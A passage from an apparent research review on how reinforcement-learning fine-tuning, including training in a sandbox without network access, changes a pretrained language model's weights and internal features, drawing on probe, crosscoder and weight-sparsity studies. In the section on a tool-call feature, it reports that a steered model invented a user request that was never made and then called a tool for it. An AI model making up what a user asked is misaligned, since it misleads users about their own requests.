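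Two of the researchers also judged what share of each agent's visual features made sense to a person, for example by consistently picking out coins or enemies. Their ratings averaged 20% for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for those trained on 100,000. An agent trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

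Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis holds that a network usually forms features people can interpret if and only if its training data varies enough at the same level of abstraction. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Their interpretability ratings for the 100-level agents ranged from 4% to 53%. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Features that people cannot interpret may still carry useful information.

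There is better evidence that the interpretable features affect behaviour. In an agent trained on constantly changing levels, the researchers edited the weights to suppress its detection of buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed.

Wijmans and colleagues trained one of their blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. It reached every target in that house and none in any other because, without variety in its training, it had memorised routes instead of learning how to explore.

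### Taking actions away

In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (2020), Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues connected the actions an agent takes with the information it needs. They trained three agents in a 12 by 12 by 12 grid. Each agent could move in all three dimensions, but its reward always lay in one particular plane through its starting point, so a well-trained agent had no reason to leave that plane.

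The researchers then trained another network to summarise an agent's position for three predictors, each of which estimated a different agent's future rewards. Training penalised the network for each piece of information it passed on. It learned to store the three coordinates in three separate neurons and to send each predictor only the two that its agent needed.

In a second example, such a network received data on two charged particles and had to supply the information other networks needed to aim them. Those tasks depended on the charges only through their product, so the network stored the product rather than the individual charges. As a result, it could not distinguish pairs of charges with the same product. When the researchers split the network in two, so that each half received data on only one particle, each half stored that particle's charge.

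In their formal description of the grid, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues discard any action that a trained agent takes less often than it would by choosing at random. They note that this generally restricts what the agent observes as well. For example, an agent that stops moving vertically also stops seeing other heights. The same difficulty arises with a container that has no network access. However, the agents in the grid avoided the discarded actions even though nobody had blocked them. The compact representation is also in the separate network, which was trained with a penalty that ordinary RL lacks.

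The Othello study includes a test that comes a little closer to removing an action. Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, from the training data, which eliminated a quarter of all possible games. The retrained model still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games it had not seen. But C5 can still occur later in a game, and the four openings are equivalent by symmetry, so the remaining data contained much information about the missing games. Handling a missing opening is much easier than handling an action that never appears in training.

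None of these studies, including the two from 2025, trains otherwise identical agents that differ only in their action sets. The corridor with the panel and the breaker would be an easy place to try this. Only one of two robots could open the panel, but both would see the breaker's lamp. If the lamp lit up only occasionally, a probe could test whether the robot that cannot open the panel still represents the breaker's last known setting.

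### Why this evidence transfers poorly to pretrained models

The agent trained in one house failed elsewhere because it had never learned to find its way around an unfamiliar building. The concern about a language model that enters a container after pretraining is that it might lose something it already knows. Experiments on agents trained from scratch can show that a closed environment fails to teach a fact, but they cannot test for this kind of loss.

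The CoinRun agents had only their training levels to learn from, whereas a language model has also learned from web text. That text may include many examples of a download command that never works in the container, with explanations of what it does. The container's poor coverage of downloads would explain why the model learns little more about them there, but not why it would forget what it had already learned.

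*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes a good representation as one with enough information for an agent to find the best policy, but not so much that it slows learning. A network trained from scratch approaches this balance by acquiring features that help it earn reward, whereas a pretrained model starts with many features that its new task does not need and may be able to ignore them without removing them.

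Broad pretraining does not guarantee a coherent world model. Vafa and colleagues gave several large language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result suggests that some gaps in an agent's knowledge may predate its training in a restricted action space.

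Researchers studying Othello also knew exactly what to look for, because the state of 64 squares completely describes the board. Researchers have no comparable list of what a language model should represent about the internet, so they have no complete standard to check it against. They can compare a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from, starting with how much its weights have changed.

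## How far fine-tuning moves a pretrained model's weights

RL changes a policy by adjusting the scores the model uses to pick its next action or, in a language model, its next token. An example with three actions shows how much training adjusts the score of an action that the agent cannot take.

### The score of a missing action

Suppose a policy gives each action b a score z_b and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, p(b) = exp(z_b) / Σ exp(z_c), where the sum runs over all actions. If the agent takes action a and earns a reward, training raises log p(a). The effect of each score on that quantity is

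∂ log p(a) / ∂z_b = 1[a = b] − p(b)

where 1[a = b] is 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a reward for the first action, the three scores move in proportion to 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The third action becomes less likely even though the agent never tried it.

Now suppose the designers mask the third action, so that its probability is zero whatever its score. The other two probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and the adjustments become 0.375, −0.375 and 0. If the designers lift the mask after one step of size 1, the third action's score will be unchanged, but its probability will be 0.176 instead of 0.2, only because the first action's score has gone up.

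A container, unlike a mask, still lets the model write a download command. The average push on the score of action b is p(b) × (R(b) − R̄), where p(b) is the action's probability, R(b) is the average reward after it, and R̄ is the average reward over all actions. Suppose the third of three actions is a download with probability 0.2 that always ruins the attempt, for a reward of 0, while the other two always succeed, for a reward of 1. The push on the download is then 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16. By the time its probability has fallen to 0.01, the push is only about −0.01, so training suppresses the command quickly at first and then very slowly. If the agent finishes the task despite the failed download, the average push is zero.

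A network computes every action's score from the same weights, so a training step that raises one action's score can also change the score of an action the network never tried, or the features used to compute that score.

### Features that the training data never touches

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, using a simple two-layer model, f(x) = vᵀBx. The matrix B turns an input x into features, and the output layer v takes a weighted sum of them to give an answer. If the model's error on a training example is e, one gradient step of size η changes B by 2ηe·vxᵀ. If an input u is at right angles to every training input, xᵀu is zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the features of u. But it does change v, so the model's answer for u can still change.

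A small example shows the harm this can do. Let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂, and let pretraining supply the perfect feature, B = (1, 1), so that the right output weight is v = 1. The output weight starts at 0, and only x₁ varies in the training data. Gradient descent with very small steps raises v and the first entry of B together, keeping the difference of their squares constant, and stops when their product is 1. This leaves v at about 0.79 and B at about (1.27, 1). The model now answers correctly for x₁, but for the input (0, 1) it answers 0.79 instead of 1, because its feature for x₂ is unchanged and the output weight is too small. If x₁ stands for what an agent meets in its container and x₂ for the internet, the model has kept its knowledge of the internet but answers wrongly about it.

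Kumar and colleagues found the same trade-off in real image classifiers. They tested ten shifts between training and test data, for example from sketches to photographs and paintings. Fine-tuning the whole network gave higher average accuracy than training only the output layer on familiar data (85.1% versus 82.9%), but lower accuracy on unfamiliar data (59.3% versus 66.2%). Training the output layer first and then the whole network was best on both, at 85.7% and 68.9%.

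However, the exact result for unvisited directions does not hold in deep networks. In a 50-layer network fine-tuned on photographs of animals, the features of kinds of animal left out of the photographs moved by 0.0167 on average, almost as much as the 0.0188 for the kinds included. A polar bear and a black bear share edges, fur and outline, and the network has no separate weights for each. Text about web servers and text about local files overlap at least as much. Leaving a topic out of fine-tuning therefore does not prevent its features from changing, although training on related topics may also help to maintain them.

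Where the output layer began in a good position, the features moved only about a twentieth as far. A language model normally keeps its pretrained output layer when RL begins, so it is closer to this case than to the worked example. (Developers sometimes attach a new output module to a robot controller, which is one reason to expect more damage there.)

### Counting the weights that change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after fine-tuning. RL changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights across seven algorithms and ten models. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through more than 8,000 steps of RL, yet 86% of its weights did not change.

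RL changes few of the weights, but the changes are spread across nearly all layers and have almost full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum rank. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can have full rank with only 1,000 non-zero entries out of a million, all on the diagonal, so a sparse update can affect every direction of a layer's input.

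How many weights change seems to depend more on the kind of training data than on whether the method is called RL. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. A preference-based method that Mukherjee and colleagues count as RL left only about 7% unchanged when its data came from outside the model's usual output. An explicit penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without).

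### How much of the sparsity is rounding

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with seven bits for the fraction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the format rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003, and common optimisers move a weight by about that much per step, so the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction. Higher learning rates tend to destabilise RL, so most individual steps stay below the threshold.

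Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed just as well, and the sparsity vanished. Much of the unchanged 70% to 95% thus consists of weights whose updates were too small to be recorded in the original number format. The share of unchanged weights also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues treated differences below 0.00001 as zero, and with a far stricter tolerance the share in their sparsest model drops from 96% to 72%.

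RL still changes fewer weights than supervised training when the measurement allows for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that adjusts to the size of each weight and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The two lowest RL figures, 36% and 38%, come from long runs on a mixture of tasks. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the share of unchanged weights shrinks as RL continues. Short academic runs may therefore understate how many weights would change over months of training in a frontier laboratory.

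Zhu and colleagues argue that RL tends to change certain weights even apart from rounding, and that rounding amplifies this tendency. They compared five RL models that started from the same pretrained model but used different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, against about 43% expected by chance. When they rotated a layer's weights in a way that left the model's output the same, the overlap in that layer fell to chance. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights influence which weights change, but rounding could still be part of the reason. Smaller updates survive rounding when the weight itself is small, the changed weights were disproportionately small, and rotation alters which weights are small.

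*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) similarly counts changed weights in models that learn what their own actions do, using a simulated household described in text and a simulated customer-service desk. One copy of a model was trained to imitate the recorded result of each action. Another was trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewarded predictions that were close in meaning to the real result. RL changed a smaller share of the weights than imitation did. After both copies went through further RL on the tasks themselves, the imitation copy still had a much higher share of changed weights, while the other copy's share was close to that of a model trained only on the tasks.

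The RL copy also forgot less, losing 2.4 percentage points on a test of general knowledge after training on the household tasks, compared with 10.1 for the copy trained by imitation. With a newer model and the customer-service tasks, the losses were only 0.3 and 0.7 points. The RL copy also made better decisions after training, so a model can seemingly learn something about its environment with a modest number of weight changes. A low count of changed weights therefore doesn't rule out that a model has learned something new about its container.

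### Stretches and rotations

Counting weights treats them all alike. Singular value decomposition gives a better idea of what a layer does by splitting its weight matrix into three parts, W = UΣVᵀ. The layer maps each column of V, an input direction, to the matching column of U, an output direction, and scales it by the corresponding singular value in Σ. The directions with the largest singular values are the principal ones.

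Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotates the principal directions of the original model's weights or changes their singular values. Supervised fine-tuning produced larger rotations and more drift, including in a comparison where the two methods had reached similar scores in mathematics. They saw the same stability in agents trained by RL to do household tasks in text, shop on a simulated website, search the web and repair software. The web-search and software agents both started from Qwen3-8B, so directly comparing their updates would roughly test whether an agent's tools affect its weights, but the study does not make this comparison.

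He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, reach a partly different conclusion. They mainly studied supervised training, and found that it multiplies nearly all singular values by a common factor α and turns the input and output directions by almost the same rotation Q:

W_after ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

The two rotations must match for the model to work. When He and Cao undid the rotation in the attention layers on one side only, the model wrote nonsense and scored 0% on all four tests. When they rebuilt the missing rotation from the other side, its score on school-level mathematics problems recovered to 84.5%, compared with 85.1% originally.

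He and Cao saw the same pattern in three RL models and concluded that RL and supervised training have essentially identical effects on the weights. This conflicts with Zhu and colleagues less than it seems to, because He and Cao's formula describes the form of a change, while Zhu and colleagues measure its size. Two methods can both rotate a layer in matched pairs while one rotates it much further. The close match in RL models is also weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, because if RL hardly turns the directions at all, the two rotations will match almost automatically. Both studies support the narrower claim that RL leaves the pretrained structure largely in place.

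### Why RL stays near its starting point

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small changes to the source of the training examples. In the RL they study, the examples are the model's own attempts, so each step only reweights existing behaviour. Supervised examples can come from anywhere, and training moves the model towards them even if it initially assigned them very low probability.

They measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same outputs:

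D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence of q from p is zero if the two are identical and grows as q favours outputs that are unlikely under p. Suppose the original policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the third action always fails and the others always succeed. Many policies earn full reward, and the closest to the original is (0.625, 0.375, 0), at a distance of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Training on examples that always show the second action would also give full reward, but at a distance of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20.

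Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for one-step tasks with pass-or-fail rewards and a suitably simple family of policies, RL converges to the closest successful policy, a principle they call RL's Razor. Neural networks satisfy these assumptions only approximately. In the example, the closest successful policy is exactly the masked one, which drops the failing action and keeps the others in their old proportions. If the principle holds for training in a container, the policy should narrow but otherwise change little. For example, a policy that dropped only the 1.9% of attempts in which Du and colleagues' agents downloaded the published fix would be only about 0.02 away from the original.

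To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot controller on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on older skills hardly changed, while the supervised models improved at the cost of those skills. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier that the researchers could train to completion, it explained 96%. (These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original policy to the new one. The direction in the formula did nearly as well in the classifier, at 93%.)

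Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour, rather than on the algorithm. An RL method that learned only from successes, with no penalty for failures, preserved old skills about as well as the standard one. The small classifier forgot even less than under RL when it was trained on supervised labels calculated to be as close as possible to its original behaviour. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training a model to imitate its own answers leaves most of its weights unchanged. The results also suggest a risk in the usual order of training, in which imitation comes before RL. If the model imitates sessions recorded from another agent in a sandbox, that stage may disturb its general knowledge more than the RL that follows.

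Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. They scored how closely each model preserved the original's pattern of similarities between paragraphs, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The RL models scored 0.94 and the supervised models 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to measuring whether RL disturbs representations of the wider world, and it shows only a slight disturbance. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers do not know whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

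### Small changes in weights and large changes in function

The size of the weight change is a poor predictor of how much a model forgets. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small classifier, three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some models forgot a lot even though their weights changed little, and the reverse also happened. Zhu and colleagues applied a rotation that rewrote a layer's weights without affecting the output, which is an extreme case of large change without forgetting.

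Small weight changes can also have large effects, which is a bigger problem for anyone who finds sparse updates reassuring. If 30 layers in a row each amplify a signal by an extra 1%, it ends up about 35% stronger. If an agent always takes the action with the higher score, and two actions score 2.00 and 2.01, raising the lower score by 0.02 reverses its choice. A layer's function can also change while its singular values stay the same. A layer that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged has the same singular values, 2 and 1, as a layer that does the reverse. Zhu and colleagues' check on rotations would detect that swap, but it covers only the principal directions, and RL makes most of its changes elsewhere.

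Suppose a model represents a distinction that matters for the container, such as "the remote server is down" versus "this machine has no network", along a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional activation. Training could erase that direction and leave the other 4,095 alone. The overall similarity score would hardly change, particularly on Wikipedia paragraphs, because few of them concern failed connections. To find such a loss, researchers have to compare the two models feature by feature, for example with a crosscoder.

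## Comparisons of internal features before and after training

To check whether a trained model still distinguishes a dead server from a missing network, researchers can copy activations between it and the original model, apply a probe fitted on one model to the other, or describe both models with a shared list of features. These methods can detect when the trained model reuses the original's features, but each can miss changes that matter for an agent trained in a container.

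### Copying activations from one model to another

Causal tracing finds where a network carries information about a fact. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as one that puts Paris in France and one that puts Seattle there. The researchers record the model's activations at every layer and token position while it classifies each statement as true or false. They then run the model on the false statement again, replacing one activation with the one from the same layer and position in the true statement. If this shifts the model's output towards "true", the activation at that location carries information about the fact.

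The researchers measure the effect of the replacement with log(P(true)/P(false)). If the replacement raises the probability of "true" from 0.1 to 0.8, and "false" has the remaining probability in each case, the measure rises from −2.2 to 1.4. Repeating the procedure for every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs, maps where the model holds facts of this kind.

Du, Li and colleagues compared two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with two fine-tuned versions of each. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other was a finished chat model. For Llama, the original and fine-tuned maps had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements, including one drawn from the fine-tuning data. For Mistral, 13 of 14 correlations were at least 0.967. In the exception, the supervised model gave "true" an average probability of 78% on false statements, which limited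 what the method could measure.

Two models could store a fact in the same place but encode it differently, so the researchers also copied activations between models. Copying from the original model into the fine-tuned one almost always worked, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. They conclude that fine-tuned models can still use the old representations of facts but have also developed new ones. The new representations may just encode old facts in a different form, since the statements are about things like cities and Spanish words, which the original models had mostly learned already.

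Causal tracing can miss a fact that the model holds in several places, because replacing one copy may not change the answer. It also needs a question whose answer depends on the distinction being tested. For the container, researchers could give a model two matching error logs, one from a dead server and one from a machine without a network, and ask whether another website would load.

### Applying an old probe to a new model

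A probe fitted on the original model can test whether the fine-tuned model still encodes a concept the same way. Du, Li and colleagues averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the model's "truth direction". On the chat version of Llama, a probe built from the original model's direction was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than one built from the chat model's own. Adding the original model's direction to the chat model's activations also flipped its true-or-false answers about as well as adding the chat model's own direction.

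Fine-tuning changed how the chat model represents refusal, a decision about what to do, much more than how it represents truth. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the original model's direction only cut it to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the original model's made it refuse only 8%. Fine-tuning is also known to change models' confidence in their answers, but the researchers could not explain why, because the neurons they expected to control confidence were largely the same before and after.

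A probe fitted before training can fail afterward even when the model still represents the same information. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examined how a model represents the difference between reasoning tasks and factual recall, before and after RL. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of task in both versions of the model, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only about 0.45 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Unrelated directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the direction had changed substantially but was still related to the old one.

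Suppose that after training, two situations produce activations centred 3 units on either side of a boundary, with a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction. A probe fitted to these activations would classify 99.9% of cases correctly. If a probe fitted before training has a direction with a cosine of 0.45 to the new one, the centres lie only 1.35 units from the old probe's boundary, and the old probe would classify 91% correctly. The drop would look like lost knowledge, although the activations still contain all the information.

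An old probe can also succeed because training barely changed the model's activations. In a preliminary test for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the activations of RL-trained models had average cosines of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, and the old probes worked almost perfectly. The paper leaves these models out of its results because they changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

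### A shared list of features

A crosscoder can find differences between models that nobody thought to probe for. Each model processes the same text, and an encoder combines the models' activations for each token into one list of feature strengths, most of them zero. A separate decoder for each model then approximates that model's activations from the list. Each feature therefore has one output vector per model, and the vector's length indicates how much the feature contributes to that model.

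Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, built a crosscoder for three models at once: a base model, a supervised version and an RL version. They scored how strongly each feature belongs to each model. For the RL version the score is

‖d_RL‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_SFT‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

where d is the feature's vector in each model and SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. If all three lengths are 2, each model scores one third. If the lengths are 0.1 for the base model, 1.8 for the supervised one and 0.1 for the RL one, the supervised model scores 0.9 and the feature is almost exclusive to it.

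Both versions trained on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and, in a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B. RL rewarded correct final answers, while supervised training imitated full solutions written by a larger model. In both cases, the trained model shared most of its features with the base model. However, supervised training produced many features found almost only in the new model and discarded some of the base model's, while RL did little of either. The loss of general skills followed the same pattern. On a set of science questions, the smaller base model scored 78.5%, its RL version 89.5% and its supervised version 51.8%.

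Both versions were trained on the same problems but not the same text, and supervised training used a learning rate 50 times higher. The contrast may therefore come from how far training moved each model from its original behaviour, as Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest, and not from RL itself. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast by building hybrids that draw on a base model's mechanisms. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement from RL, but only 11% of the improvement from supervised training on another model's reasoning.

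Shi and colleagues then looked for features behind the RL models' gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were much more active in the RL model on all five question sets. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. They set these features to zero in the RL models, and to a fixed high value in the base models. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy on such questions, in percentage points. They did not use the last two sets in the table to choose the features.

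| Questions | RL 4B, features removed | RL 7B, features removed | Base 4B, features amplified | Base 7B, features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
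| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues infer that the base model already had the knowledge but did not activate it. The larger effects support this, but the choice of questions exaggerates all of them. The base model got all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance could only raise its accuracy, and random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. Any disturbance to the RL model could only lower its accuracy, because it got them all right.

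In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled version of this test. They fitted one dictionary of features to a small Qwen model and to 13 checkpoints saved during its RL training on mathematics. About ten features changed the most, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as the start of a new step. Adding the strengthened features to the base model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL model. Adding random directions did not have this effect. Accuracy changed much less when the graders ignored format, although another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy ignoring format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Short RL runs may therefore mostly teach presentation, while longer training improves reasoning somewhat.

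The largest feature change near the model's output was more than four times the largest in an early layer. Shi and colleagues' crosscoders covered only a middle layer, so they may have missed some of what RL changed.

Scores based on vector length can also miss mergers between features, which matters for the container. Suppose the base model has separate features for a dead server and a missing network, and training merges the two states. The crosscoder still needs both features to rebuild the base model's activations, but in the trained model their vectors could have normal lengths and point in the same direction. The score would count both features as shared, so researchers would have to compare directions as well as lengths to detect the merger.

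### A feature for tool calls

An agent that learns to use tools gains a new kind of action, so it is useful for testing whether new actions require new representations. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by RL to write structured tool calls. It uses crosscoders that reserve some features for each model and share the rest between them.

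In one of these crosscoders, strengthening a single feature reserved for the RL model increased that model's rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 test prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). With a crosscoder that had no reserved features, the best result was a gain of 70 points and required 33 features. The single feature responds to the markers and standard wording around a tool call and does not seem to represent what tools do.

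The researchers counted a call as correct if it named one of the tools listed in the prompt. In one of their examples, the unsteered model asked the user to clarify what they wanted. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model made up a request to split a list of numbers, then called a tool suited to that request. The feature seems to make the model more likely to call a tool, whether or not a call is appropriate.

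When the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, the model named a suitable tool in 6.8% of cases on average, up from zero, but never produced the required format. They suggest that the choice of tool depends partly on shared features, while the format depends on features specific to the RL model. The result is weak evidence about what the base model could do by itself, because the crosscoders were also trained on the RL model's activations. Shportko and colleagues say they do not claim that RL created an ability the base model completely lacked.

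A crosscoder of this design always has features exclusive to the RL model, so finding one does not prove that RL created a new representation. The results are more consistent with RL adding a small detector for the format of a call, which draws on knowledge the model already had. If an agent in a container stops trying to download files, training may have weakened whatever triggers the download command without weakening the model's knowledge of what the command does. The experiment did not test this.

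### Evidence that RL restructures models

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured how strongly the parts of a model influence one another. They treated each attention or feed-forward block as a node, with a connection to every later block that receives its output. To estimate a connection's importance, they multiplied the signal it carries by the gradient of the model's loss at the receiving end. They did this for four pairs of models, all with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a supervised model and a further-trained version of it, and both were tested on mathematics problems that both had solved.

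In the three pairs trained by RL on the model's own attempts, the average importance generally rose and its distribution became more varied. On the longest excerpts from one benchmark, the average increased by 7% in one pair and 13% in another. The fourth pair, trained on fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, showed no clear increase.

These results measure how much the model relies on its connections, not what information they carry. If a connection carries a signal of 2 and the gradient is 0.1, its importance is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If training raises the gradient to 0.15, the importance rises to 0.3 although the signal is unchanged. The researchers also measured each model on its own written solutions, so some of the difference may come from differences in the text.

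Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, make the stronger claim that RL "fundamentally restructures" how models represent and process reasoning problems. Their probes tended to predict an answer's correctness more accurately from RL models' activations than from supervised models' activations. They also replaced the output of each layer with its average. This did progressively more damage in deeper layers of the RL models, but about the same damage throughout the supervised models.

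Both findings come from comparing RL models with supervised ones, so they don't establish what RL changed. If the base model already relied more on its deeper layers, RL may have preserved that reliance while supervised training reduced it. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* includes base models and reports that mathematical reasoning depends on a few critical layers. The same layers remain critical after instruction tuning, RL or training on another model's outputs. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RL improves arithmetic by changing the final distribution of outputs rather than the internal representations of reasoning errors.

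### What counts as restructuring

The same experiment can be read as showing a large change in a model's representations or no change in the information they contain. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used RL to train three small language models on noughts and crosses. They plotted one model's activations in two dimensions and measured how cleanly the main axis separated boards by properties such as whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. In a middle layer, the statistic for turn fell from 5,285 to 316, while the one for progress rose from 274 to 2,330. Such plots distort distances, so the exact numbers mean little, but the change is large. Yet Nagar and Tan conclude that RL neither added nor removed information about these concepts, and only changed which of them dominated.

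Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to call restructuring.

| Possible meaning of "restructuring" | Evidence on RL |
|---|---|
| Information appears or disappears | Little sign of it (Nagar and Tan) |
| Features appear or disappear | Few do (Shi and colleagues) |
| The same information is encoded in a new direction | A large change in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, almost none in the models that *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* set aside |
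| Connections become more influential | Yes, for mathematics (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Different layers become important | Disputed between Rahman and colleagues and *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* |

Only the last row may show a real disagreement about facts, and comparing all three kinds of model in one experiment could settle it. The differences in the third row probably reflect how much each training run changed the model. The first two rows matter most for whether an agent keeps its knowledge of the internet, and the evidence in them favours the view that it does.

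Changes in the other rows can still affect what an agent does. *RL Enhances Knowledge Navigation* compared models on tasks such as looking up medical codes in a hierarchy, where RL models scored 24 percentage points higher than base models. The models represented facts similarly, with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.92, but differed more in how they processed questions (0.65 to 0.73). Prompts that guided the models through the hierarchy cut the gap to 7 points. Much of the gap therefore came from differences in how well the models found knowledge they both had.

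*Reasoning as State Transition* finds that fine-tuning does little to improve a model's representations at the start of a problem, but changes how they shift as the model writes its answer. An agent in a container works over many turns, so comparing activations at the end of the first prompt could miss changes that appear only after several failed commands.

Nagar and Tan also gave their models boards that could never occur in a legal game. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, but the models kept suggesting ordinary moves. The probes may have detected simple properties of the input, such as too many noughts. Even so, an agent could also represent signs that its surroundings are unusual without acting on them.

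### From mathematics to sandboxes

Most of these models were trained on mathematics or chat, and none of the studies compared two models that differed only in the actions available to them. Training on mathematics problems is unlikely to change features about servers and networks. Training a coding agent in a container is more likely to change them, because the agent may activate those features thousands of times, often just before a command fails.

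*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closer to this situation. The researchers used RL to train language models in a maze designed to have no prior meaning for them, then extracted one vector from rewarded attempts and another from punished ones. In tasks unrelated to the maze, the punishment vector made the models more likely to produce words about failure and impossibility. The researchers conclude that RL drew on a representation the base model already had of how well or badly things are going relative to its goals. If training in a container linked that representation to network access, an agent might treat downloads as hopeless even on a connected machine, while still describing accurately how they work.

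Shi and colleagues' three-model crosscoder could compare a base model with two copies, one trained with network access and one without. Its training data would need to include plenty of text about failed and successful connections, because it learns to reconstruct typical activations, and leaving out a rare distinction would barely increase its reconstruction error.

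## Language models trained to act in text and puzzle worlds

In a small planning puzzle, researchers know every fact about the world and every possible action. They can choose which actions a model sees during training, then check what it represents about the others. These experiments resemble the container case more closely than the work on mathematics and chat does, because the models learn to act in a world and the training data omits some valid actions.

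### Direct plans and random walks

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter open model, on plans for two classic puzzles. In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves one block at a time to build a given set of stacks. It can pick up a block only if it holds nothing and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, an airplane carries packages between locations. Each training example gave the goal, the starting state and a list of valid actions, but not the states in between.

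The researchers trained separate copies of the model on three kinds of plan:

- Optimal plans, from a conventional planning program, went efficiently to the goal.
- Random walks took any valid action at each step, and the state where the walk ended became the goal.
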